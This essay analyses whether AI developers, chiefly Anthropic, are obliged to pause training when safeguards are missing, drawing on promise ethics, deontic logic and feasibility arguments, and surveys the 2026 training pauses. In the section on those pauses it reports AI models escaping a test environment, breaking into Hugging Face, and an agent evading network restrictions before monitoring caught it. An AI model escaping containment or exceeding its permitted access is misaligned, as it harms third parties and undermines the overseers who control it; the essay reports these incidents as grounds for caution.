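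Step 2 is less certain than Anthropic's November declaration makes it look. Anthropic originally defined AI R&D-5 as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, in one year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold growth in effective compute per year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. The threshold it declared met in November 2026 has a different baseline and an additional condition about the cause of the acceleration, so meeting it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a good case that it hadn't.

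Step 5 is easy to support for short pauses. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks that applied to training as well as release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

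State-proof security might take years, much longer than six weeks, and a pause that long could ruin the company. But the company would still be able to pause, at least on Vranas's strict account of "can". If it went bankrupt, it would stop training models, although its creditors might then sell the weights to someone less careful.

### Objections to the inference

The rule behind step 6 has a well-known odd consequence, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. If someone ought to post a letter, the rule implies that they also ought to post it or burn it, because anyone who posts it does one or the other. Some philosophers think this conclusion is true but misleading to state, while others reject the rule. The argument for a pause needs only a narrower rule, that a person who ought to do at least one of two things, and can do only one of them, ought to do that one.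 Rejecting Ross's conclusion about the letter is therefore no reason to excuse the bicycle borrower.

It may also matter that pausing, the only remaining option, is a bad one. The duty to pause in step 6 could be outweighed, like other duties that come from promises. Someone who opposes a pause can therefore accept all six steps and argue that the consequences of pausing would be too bad, which is a different defence from infeasibility.

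A harder objection is that "until" usually implies that the wait will end. A man might promise his parents that he won't marry until his elder sister does, expecting to wait a year or two. If she then becomes a nun, few people would think that he must stay single for life. A promise to pause until a safeguard is ready might likewise have an unstated limit, if everyone assumed that the safeguard would eventually be ready.

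This would be a good reason to release a developer if the safeguard were impossible in principle. It is a weaker reason when the safeguard is security that might take five years, especially since Anthropic had warned in 2023 that some safeguards might need breakthroughs. We would also expect the brother to talk to his parents before he booked the church. Someone who made a promise with an unstated limit has grounds to ask for release, and perhaps to complain if the others refuse, but it would be strange for him to decide alone that the limit had passed.

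A pause also can't undo training if a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model. The older policies covered this case. In 2023, Anthropic promised to lock down access to the weights of a model that had passed the next safety level during training, and to have senior staff decide at once whether the danger justified deleting them. So a developer can hold back before training by not building the model, and afterwards by keeping it from users, restricting its own staff's access, or deleting it.

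### Duties that begin when another duty fails

It may be more accurate to describe Anthropic's promise as a main duty with a fallback than as "safeguard or pause." The developer ought to have the safeguard, and if it doesn't, it ought to pause. "Safeguard or pause" makes the two options look equally good, but Anthropic clearly hoped to have the safeguards.

Philosophers call a duty of the second sort a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies when a person has not done what they were supposed to do. Ordinary life is full of them. You ought not to hit a parked car, but if you do, you ought to leave a note. In a short paper of 1963, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are surprisingly hard to put into formal logic. His example has four statements:

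1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These four statements seem consistent, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The first two imply that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, the last two imply that he ought not to, and that logic doesn't allow both duties at once.

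Many logicians respond by treating conditional duties as a separate kind of statement. They write "given that there is no safeguard, the developer ought to pause" as O(P | ¬S), and interpret it to mean that pausing is the best option available in that situation. The main duty, O(S), means that having the safeguard is the best option overall. A developer can have both duties without contradiction, just as a driver can have a duty to avoid a parked car and a duty to leave a note if they hit it.

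It remains unclear when the conditional duty becomes a plain duty to pause. Suppose Chisholm's man is at home and can still go. It would be odd for him to conclude that he ought not to call his neighbours just because he doesn't intend to go. He ought to go and to call them. Patricia Greenspan argued in 1975 that such a conditional duty becomes a plain duty once the person can no longer change the condition. After the last train has left, the man has a plain duty not to say that he is coming.

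Greenspan's account requires that the developer be unable to build the safeguard in time, and the infeasibility defence supplies exactly that. If the developer could still build the safeguard, it might reply to calls for a pause by saying that its duty is to do so. Once it has shown that it can't, it can no longer give that reply. Its inability may cancel the main duty, but the fallback duty to pause still applies, because that duty holds whenever the safeguard is missing, for whatever reason. Stronger proof that the safeguard is infeasible therefore strengthens the case that the developer must pause.

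A developer that can't build the safeguard shouldn't go ahead, whether its promise treated the pause as an equal alternative or as a fallback. If it promised "safeguard or pause" as equal alternatives, pausing keeps the promise in full. If the pause was a fallback, a developer that pauses has still missed its main goal and may have to explain why.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

In its official explanation, the February 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it had hoped that its commitments would force its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching models, and that other companies would copy the commitments. It had expected that the measures for some later thresholds would probably be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally". By the time models reached those thresholds, it hoped, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

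Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard at what it considers a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But the expected help from governments didn't come. Anthropic attributes its rewrite of the policy to a combination of three problems: its test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels were very hard to meet alone.

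Only the third of these concerns what Anthropic could do, and the company stated it cautiously, saying that the stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic did not claim in the announcement that it was unable to pause.

A company that expects to be unable to build a safeguard alone cannot sincerely promise to do so, but it can sincerely promise not to proceed without the safeguard and hope that help arrives. So if Anthropic's recollection of what it foresaw is right, the more charitable reading of its 2023 promise is that it promised to hold back.

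In version 3.0, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

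### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky makes a fuller and franker case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he speaks only for himself. He thinks the higher thresholds required protection of the weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps similar protection against jailbreaks. He sees no plausible way to achieve this within about two years "except by either pausing AI development (potentially for years)" or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. For example, Anthropic might deploy its models only in very limited settings.

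He then says that it would not be a good idea "on the merits" for Anthropic to slow down in this way. He considers two circumstances that might change his mind.

Karnofsky doesn't think it's plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too if one company paused. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. For that reason, he rejects the common comparison of AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would all be better off if they cooperated but are each tempted to cheat.

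The other argument for pausing is that it might alarm governments into acting. But Karnofsky expects the "zone of ambiguity" about risk to last a long time. A company that paused during that period would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also suggests that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind might make a regulated slowdown less likely.

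Karnofsky has a broader objection to goals that nobody expects to reach. Anthropic's staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but he didn't find the same urgency about ASL-4. The choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for his personal record than for the world record. He also worries that very burdensome requirements encourage people to satisfy only the letter of a policy, and that such requirements turn people against safety work in general. He would rather get the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain".

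These are serious reasons, but they concern the consequences of pausing, not whether Anthropic could pause. Karnofsky calls state-proof security out of reach, but names pausing as an exception in the same sentence. He grants that a pause was possible and argues that it would do more harm than good. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

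Karnofsky argues from consequences, not infeasibility, so it would be unfair to criticise him as if he were making the infeasibility defence, and equally wrong to cite his essay as evidence that Anthropic had no choice. An argument from consequences depends on forecasts about rivals and governments, and the company that would lose most from a pause made those forecasts itself.

He also says that when he helped develop the idea in 2023, he already thought security against states was unachievable if transformative AI came very soon. He still thought it useful to agree that such security was desirable, start working on it and "figure something out" later. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month before Anthropic published version 2.1 and described the required safeguards as achievable. Others at the company may have been more optimistic, but at least one person advising on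 the policy already thought its central commitments needed to change.

### Did the escape clauses make the pause optional?

Karnofsky stresses that policies of this kind were never meant to bind careful companies while others rushed ahead. He quotes in full the escape clause METR proposed in the September 2023 post that introduced the idea of such policies. Anthropic wrote its own clauses, which changed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

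| Clause | When it applies | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | The developer believes that the risk from others' continued scaling is unacceptably high, and has exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Continue scaling in some scenarios | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe; keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone |
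| Anthropic's version 1.0, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help in defence | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult government authorities and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic's version 2.1, March 2025 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards, because its own models would add little to the risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |

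The 2023 emergency clause, which is in the main text's rules for updating the policy, is very narrow. It is meant for emergencies such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, so an ordinary commercial rival with a good model and poor security would not qualify. In a footnote about how to measure risk, Anthropic also ruled out treating its models as safer because other companies' models were dangerous. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours".

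By March 2025 Anthropic had replaced the emergency clause with a much broader one, which applied if a careless competitor posed a serious risk to the world. Readers who remembered the 2023 policy could easily have missed the change, because Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote to a paragraph about how the board approves amendments.

An escape clause adds another way to keep the promise. If E means "the conditions of the clause hold and the developer does what the clause requires", the duty becomes O(S ∨ P ∨ E). If the safeguard is impossible, the developer still has to pause or satisfy the clause. The pause would be optional only if the developer could use the clause whenever it liked.

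The 2023 clause clearly did not let Anthropic excuse itself from a pause at will. The 2025 clause came closer to doing so, because Anthropic itself would judge whether a rival's actions posed a serious risk and how much its own models added. But that clause still depended on facts about other companies. By Anthropic's own account, as of February 2026 other companies had not moved ahead without strong safeguards in the way the clause described. Anthropic also had not declared that any of its models had crossed the upper thresholds. At that point, the old policy did not require Anthropic to pause for lack of security against state attackers, but it did not excuse Anthropic from a future pause either.

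Anthropic therefore removed the commitment before it needed to use its escape clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the clause, and concedes that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one listing what would make AI safe and the other listing what they could achieve. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

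That last worry also counts against the rewrite, because other companies could learn the same lesson from seeing Anthropic scrap a commitment before it became inconvenient. Using the clause would at least have required Anthropic to admit publicly how dangerous the situation was. Version 3.0 keeps part of this requirement. If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose risks anyway, its risk report must describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But the new process starts from a decision to go ahead, whereas the old policy required a pause unless an exception applied.

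Every version of the policy also gave Anthropic a more general way out, the power to amend it. That power didn't make its commitments empty. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test as it learnt more. Someone who keeps the right to revise a promise in the light of experience has still agreed not to drop it merely because it has become a burden. Karnofsky likewise thinks that a good policy should be hard to change for bad reasons. The power to amend made the rewrite permissible under Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't establish whether the reasons for the rewrite were good enough.

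### When a promise no longer serves its purpose

The best argument against a duty to pause is that a promise can lapse when keeping it would no longer serve its purpose, even if the developer could still keep it and the promise has no escape clause. Suppose your neighbour promises to water your tomatoes while you are away, and a frost kills them on the first night. He could still water them every evening, but it would be absurd to think he should, because the promise was for the sake of the tomatoes. If Anthropic promised to pause in order to reduce the risk from AI, and pausing unilaterally would no longer reduce it, perhaps that promise has lapsed too.

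This argument depends on what the promise was for. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its scheme was intended "to avoid ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle". A pause serves that purpose whatever other companies do. The case for letting the promise lapse is much stronger if the purpose was to reduce the total risk from all developers. Since 2026, Anthropic has described that total risk as what matters, and the clause about careless rivals in version 2.1 shows that it was already thinking partly in those terms by 2025. Karnofsky remembers a third set of purposes, which were to make companies work harder on safeguards, test ideas for regulation and build agreement about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

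People who relied on the policy could only go by what Anthropic published and what its employees told them. They had good reason to think its purpose was to keep Anthropic's own models from becoming too dangerous. A promisor can't substitute a different purpose later and then say the promise no longer serves that purpose.

It also matters who decides that the purpose has failed. Anyone can see that the tomatoes are dead, but if your neighbour only believes they would do better with less water, he should call you before he stops. Some promises also exist to protect against the promisor's later judgement. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party wants the friend to keep them even if he later insists that he is fine to drive. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls argued that promising in general works a little like this, because people can plan around a promise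 only if the promisor has given up the right to break it whenever that seems best on the whole.

Karnofsky objects that people treated the policy as a way of "binding oneself to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Rigid commitments can keep a company on the wrong course, but people have most reason to protect decisions about pausing from later pressure, because the costs to the company are largest just when the pause would begin.

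Even if the purpose argument works, most of Anthropic's promise may still bind it. If frost kills your tomatoes, a neighbour who promised to water your plants still has to water the ones indoors. Similarly, if a pause stops reducing risk only when careless rivals are close behind, the promise should lapse only then. This supports an exception like the one in version 2.1, perhaps with clearer conditions, but not dropping the commitment before that situation has arisen.

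Karnofsky's best answer is that the old commitment was already doing harm by distorting how staff assessed risks and chose priorities every day. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about rivals, and it is a good reason to give staff goals they can reach. But Anthropic could have added those goals and kept the commitment. A builder can have weekly targets and still be forbidden to let anyone move in before the house is safe. Karnofsky thinks the two would have been incompatible because teams need to know which kind of work comes first. That is a real difficulty, but a company could resolve it by ranking the work, and independent assessors could relieve the pressure on its staff.

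Whether a lone pause would reduce risk is a separate question, but Anthropic evidently doesn't think holding back alone is always pointless. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the November delay. Anthropic had decided it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" before it trained its next generation of models, so it waited, even though no rival had agreed to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

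## Can a developer pause alone, and would it reduce risk?

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can hold back alone for a while. But building security against state attackers might take years, and a company that paused that long would have to withstand pressure from its investors, its rivals and perhaps its own staff. Whether that pressure makes a long pause impossible or only unattractive depends on what counts as being unable to do something.

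### Unable or unwilling?

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund discusses a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Few people would accept this excuse, because he would get to the tip if he tried to take the rubbish there. Roughly, Estlund counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. The man could stop but is unwilling to try, and unwillingness doesn't cancel a duty.

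In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?* (2016), Nicholas Southwood explains why people have conflicting intuitions about such cases. It seems unrealistic to tell someone to do what a deep fault of character will always stop them from doing, but it seems spineless to lower the standard to suit the fault. Southwood's answer, roughly, is that we use "ought" for more than one purpose. Advice about what to do next should be limited to what might really happen, but the standards we hold people to need not be. A government planning for the next two years should therefore allow for the likelihood that AI companies won't pause for long, but it can still blame a company that breaks its promise to do so.

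Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, from soft ones, such as economic and cultural conditions. Hard constraints rule something out, while soft constraints make it less likely, and people can often change them. No law of nature forces a company to train a model. Competition and impatient shareholders are soft constraints, so they make a long pause less feasible than a short one, but not infeasible.

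If feasibility is measured only by likelihood, a company determined not to pause could use its own determination as an excuse, which would be absurd. Brennan and Southwood avoid this by asking how likely someone would be to succeed if they tried. A company still has to treat other companies' unwillingness as a fact about the world. So if OpenAI won't stop, Anthropic can cite that to explain why the whole industry hasn't paused, but it can't cite its own unwillingness to explain why it hasn't paused itself. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI if Anthropic won't stop.

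### Investors, staff and rivals

Investors can make it hard for a developer to pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, although another investor called the warnings credible. Shareholders who disliked a long pause could sell their shares, refuse to put in more money or try to replace the directors. If they replaced the directors and the new board resumed training, the company would have chosen to end a pause it could have continued, even though the old directors were unable to continue it. This matters for blame, because a director who lost the job for trying to keep the promise did what could be done.

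A developer that lost its best researchers might never catch up, but their departure wouldn't force it to train anything, and in 2026 much of the pressure from staff was to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the reasons for OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an earlier call in July that involved 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies.

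Rivals can take a company's customers and hire away its researchers, and could eventually make it impossible for the company to pause and remain a leading developer. The company could still pause, just as a shopkeeper who has promised to close on Sundays can close even if the shop next door stays open and takes his customers.

On Estlund's test, none of these pressures makes a company unable to pause.

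### What stopped in 2026

Three pauses in the second half of 2026 show what the leading companies were willing to do. One involved pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Another involved reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on tasks.

| Company and announcement | What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
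|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | 20 September to 1 October | ChatGPT and the service that outside developers use |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks, with pretraining moved from November to January | Research, and sales of existing models |

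OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August pause. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The later training pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this was the first time OpenAI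 had paused any part of development for safety.

In February, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he did not believe any leading company would slow down by a significant amount because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI slowed down, partly because of its policy. Karnofsky could reply that the amount wasn't significant, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it announced the slowdown.

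The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart that training run and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

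During the pause, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's old policy had the same "safeguard or pause" requirement, though OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards after only eleven days.

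Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called it proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

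Amodei announced all this in the same essay in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He had explained in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe. A company can therefore delay one model without contradicting him. His reasons for rejecting a longer pause are about whether it is desirable, and they don't show that Anthropic is unable to pause.

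### From weeks to years

A company can survive a short pause much more easily than a long one. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps working at the same pace. A six-week pause would halve the lead, a three-month pause would erase it, and a two-year pause would leave the company 21 months behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose that lead too.

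A pause of several years would also hurt a company's finances more than a six-week delay. During a six-week delay, the company keeps selling its existing models, and few customers will leave because a launch slips into the new year. It may even find a use for the idle computers. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Over several years, customers would move to better models, and the income that paid for the pause would shrink. Anthropic's shares rose after its announcement, but investors had reason to expect training to resume within weeks or months, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would react to an indefinite pause.

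None of the three pauses stopped AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay, but even a one-week delay would be much shorter than the pause itself.

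Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but Constantin's account of the statement includes no figure.

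The pauses of 2026 don't show whether a developer could stop for years and survive. A long pause is a series of short ones, and Anthropic has already said that it may extend its delay in January. It could extend it again in March. Each extension would hurt the company more than the last, and at some point the directors might reasonably decide that the harm was too great, but there is no month in which the company would suddenly become unable to pause.

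### What rivals would gain

Even if a company can pause alone, doing so may not make anyone safer. The main worry is that less careful developers would take its place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves fast, but only 60% if somebody else does. With those odds, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, even for a company that thinks a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

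Every developer can think of itself as the one with the 80% chance. If OpenAI and Anthropic both reason this way, both will race, and at least one will be wrong about being the safer developer. The calculation also treats the speed of the race as fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own progress encourages other companies to race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. His "race to the top" strategy, in which careful companies set an example that others copy, works best for a leader, but he grants in a footnote that it still works to some extent for other companies. If Anthropic lost first place by pausing, it would therefore have less influence, but still some.

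The argument about authoritarian states is more serious, because a company in such a state might ignore any example set in California. But it doesn't always favour going ahead. If a developer can't protect its weights from state attackers, a state that is behind can catch up by stealing them. Training a better model before the security is ready may therefore shorten the developer's lead instead of extending it. Stolen weights soon go out of date, and the thief still needs enough computers to run them, but a model that can help to improve its successors would be worth stealing even if it were a few months old.

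### What safety research would lose

Anthropic also argues that a developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. How much it loses depends on the models it already has. In September, Amodei explained that he had thought it pointless to pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about more dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

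A company that stops training new models can still study its existing ones. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from them, a pause that began now would leave safety researchers with plenty of work for a year, and the company could reassign the people who build models to help. The pause would hinder their research more later, as rivals' models began to behave in ways that the company's older ones didn't. Amodei wants companies to slow down together, but his argument about what researchers could do with the extra time also applies to a company that pauses alone.

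### Would anyone believe the alarm?

A pause that gives up revenue is better evidence of what a company believes about AI risk than a warning to governments. Warnings cost almost nothing, and a company may have other reasons for issuing them, such as making its products sound powerful. A company that thought the risk was small would be unlikely to give up revenue. This is why GovAI thought that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have been a credible signal, which might have moved others to act. It did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and went ahead anyway.

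Karnofsky expects instead that governments would see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger is ambiguous. The events of 2026 give some support to both views. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails already prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic treated the pause as a sign of OpenAI's problems rather than a reason to stop too.

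By late September, Amodei and Altman had both called for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump while their companies were under new pressure. The escapes and break-ins probably contributed more to this shift than the pauses did. That suggests a pause is most persuasive after an incident that everyone can understand, and may do little when a company reports only that it can't rule out a capability.

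A pause is also a weak signal to others when it requires almost no sacrifice from the company. Investors seemed to welcome Anthropic's delay, so a sceptic can easily conclude that caution has become good for business.

A lone pause might also make it easier to pass rules for all developers. Karnofsky has found that regulators are much more willing to require practices that some companies already follow than ones nobody has tried. A company that had paused until a safeguard was ready could show regulators how it did so, and it would have a strong interest in making its rivals do the same. Karnofsky could answer that policymakers also care a lot about not slowing the industry down, so they might not copy a practice meant to slow it down. A law that required short delays until developers had particular safeguards would probably have a better chance of passing than one that required a pause of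 years.

### A model with invented numbers

The considerations on each side are easier to compare with a small model. Let one point be one percentage point of the chance of a global catastrophe. R is the risk that a developer removes by not building its next models, A is the risk that rivals add because it has stopped, and L is the harm from the safety work it can no longer do. The pause has a chance p of prompting joint action by companies or governments, which would be worth J points. The net benefit is then:

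N = R − A − L + pJ.

Suppose a pause removes 3 points of the developer's own risk, but rivals add 1 point and the lost safety work adds another. The pause also has a 10% chance of prompting joint action that would remove 5 points, which is an expected reduction of 0.5. The net reduction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, so the pause makes the world safer. If the pause removed only 1 point of the developer's own risk, the net reduction would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 points, so the pause would increase risk.

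All the numbers are invented, but changing them one or two at a time shows which disagreements matter.

| Situation | Own risk removed | Rivals' added risk | Lost safety work | Effect of the signal | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Safer developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safer developer, but a 30% chance of joint action | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
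| Very careless rivals | 3 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nobody listens | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The alarm backfires and makes joint action 10% less likely | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With the original figures for rivals, safety work and the signal, the pause is worth it whenever the developer's own risk is above 1.5 points. A risky developer should pause even if it persuades no one else to, while a fairly safe one needs a good chance of persuading others. Companies that believe they are unusually careful therefore have a reason to continue, and outsiders can't easily check whether that belief is true.

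However, Anthropic's old promise applied only when a model had crossed a threshold, or might have, and the matching safeguard was missing. R should therefore be the risk from that model without that safeguard. Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks "very small" isn't an estimate of that risk, because adequate security is one of those choices.

The length of the pause changes the other numbers. In six weeks, rivals gain little and safety research may even benefit from the extra staff, so L could be negative. Over three years, rivals may gain a lot and the company may run out of useful things to learn from its old models. A company can reasonably pause for six weeks and refuse to pause for three years, provided that it reassesses the numbers when the six weeks end. Its forecast for the third year is not a reason to refuse the six-week pause.

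### What companies could do together

If all the leading developers stopped at once, none of them would lose ground to the others. No single company can make that happen, but people can often do together what none of them could do alone, such as carrying a piano upstairs. A group has a joint ability to produce a result if each member can take an action that, combined with the others' actions, would produce it.

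The leading developers could probably pause together for a while, since each can stop its own training runs. No company can make the whole industry stop, so by the principle that "ought implies can", no company has a duty to do so. But the principle doesn't excuse any of them from doing its part in an agreed pause or from trying to arrange one.

Who has the duty to arrange a joint pause? The American philosopher Virginia Held considered a similar question in 1970. In one example, strangers on an underground train watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, though perhaps none of them could alone. Held argued that such an unorganised group can be responsible for failing to act when it is obvious what to do, and for failing to organise itself to decide when it isn't.

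Some philosophers doubt that a crowd of strangers can have duties, because it has no way of making decisions. Stephanie Collins (2013) argues instead that each individual ought to take steps towards forming a group that could act, and adjust those steps to what the others do. A passenger who shouts "you take his arms and I'll take his legs" has done this even if nobody responds, but one who looks out of the window has not, even if he later says that he couldn't have managed it alone.

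A developer could do much the same by publicly offering to pause if its main rivals do. Unlike a lone pause, the offer would lose the developer nothing if its rivals refused, and it would get what it said it wanted if they accepted. In the example where the developer's own risk is 1 point, pausing alone raises overall risk by 0.5 points. An offer with even a 5% chance of leading to joint action that cut risk by 5 points would lower expected risk by 0.25 points, assuming the negotiations themselves did no harm.

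Karnofsky comes close to accepting this. He says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like an alternative. But that depends partly on what Anthropic offers. A joint pause will never seem likely if every company waits for it to seem likely before offering to join one. Karnofsky may be right that some rivals would take advantage of a pause. Anthropic could find out by offering them a joint pause, or it could ask governments to make one binding.

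GovAI agrees that companies face a real collective action problem, but thinks that by Anthropic's own logic the company should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts had lagged as of early 2026. A company that cites its rivals' behaviour as the reason for dropping a promise should be among the strongest supporters of rules that would change that behaviour.

Arranging a joint pause isn't simple, even for companies that want one. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Each company would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. Until these problems are solved, the companies are less able to pause together than they appear, and each has an obligation to work on solving them.

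### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, both Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI proposed ways for developers to slow down together. Amodei's essay outlines a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a rule against training or deploying more capable models without matching safeguards. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could do more for a joint pause than any of the delays, because they would tell other companies and governments whether Anthropic was keeping its side of an agreement.

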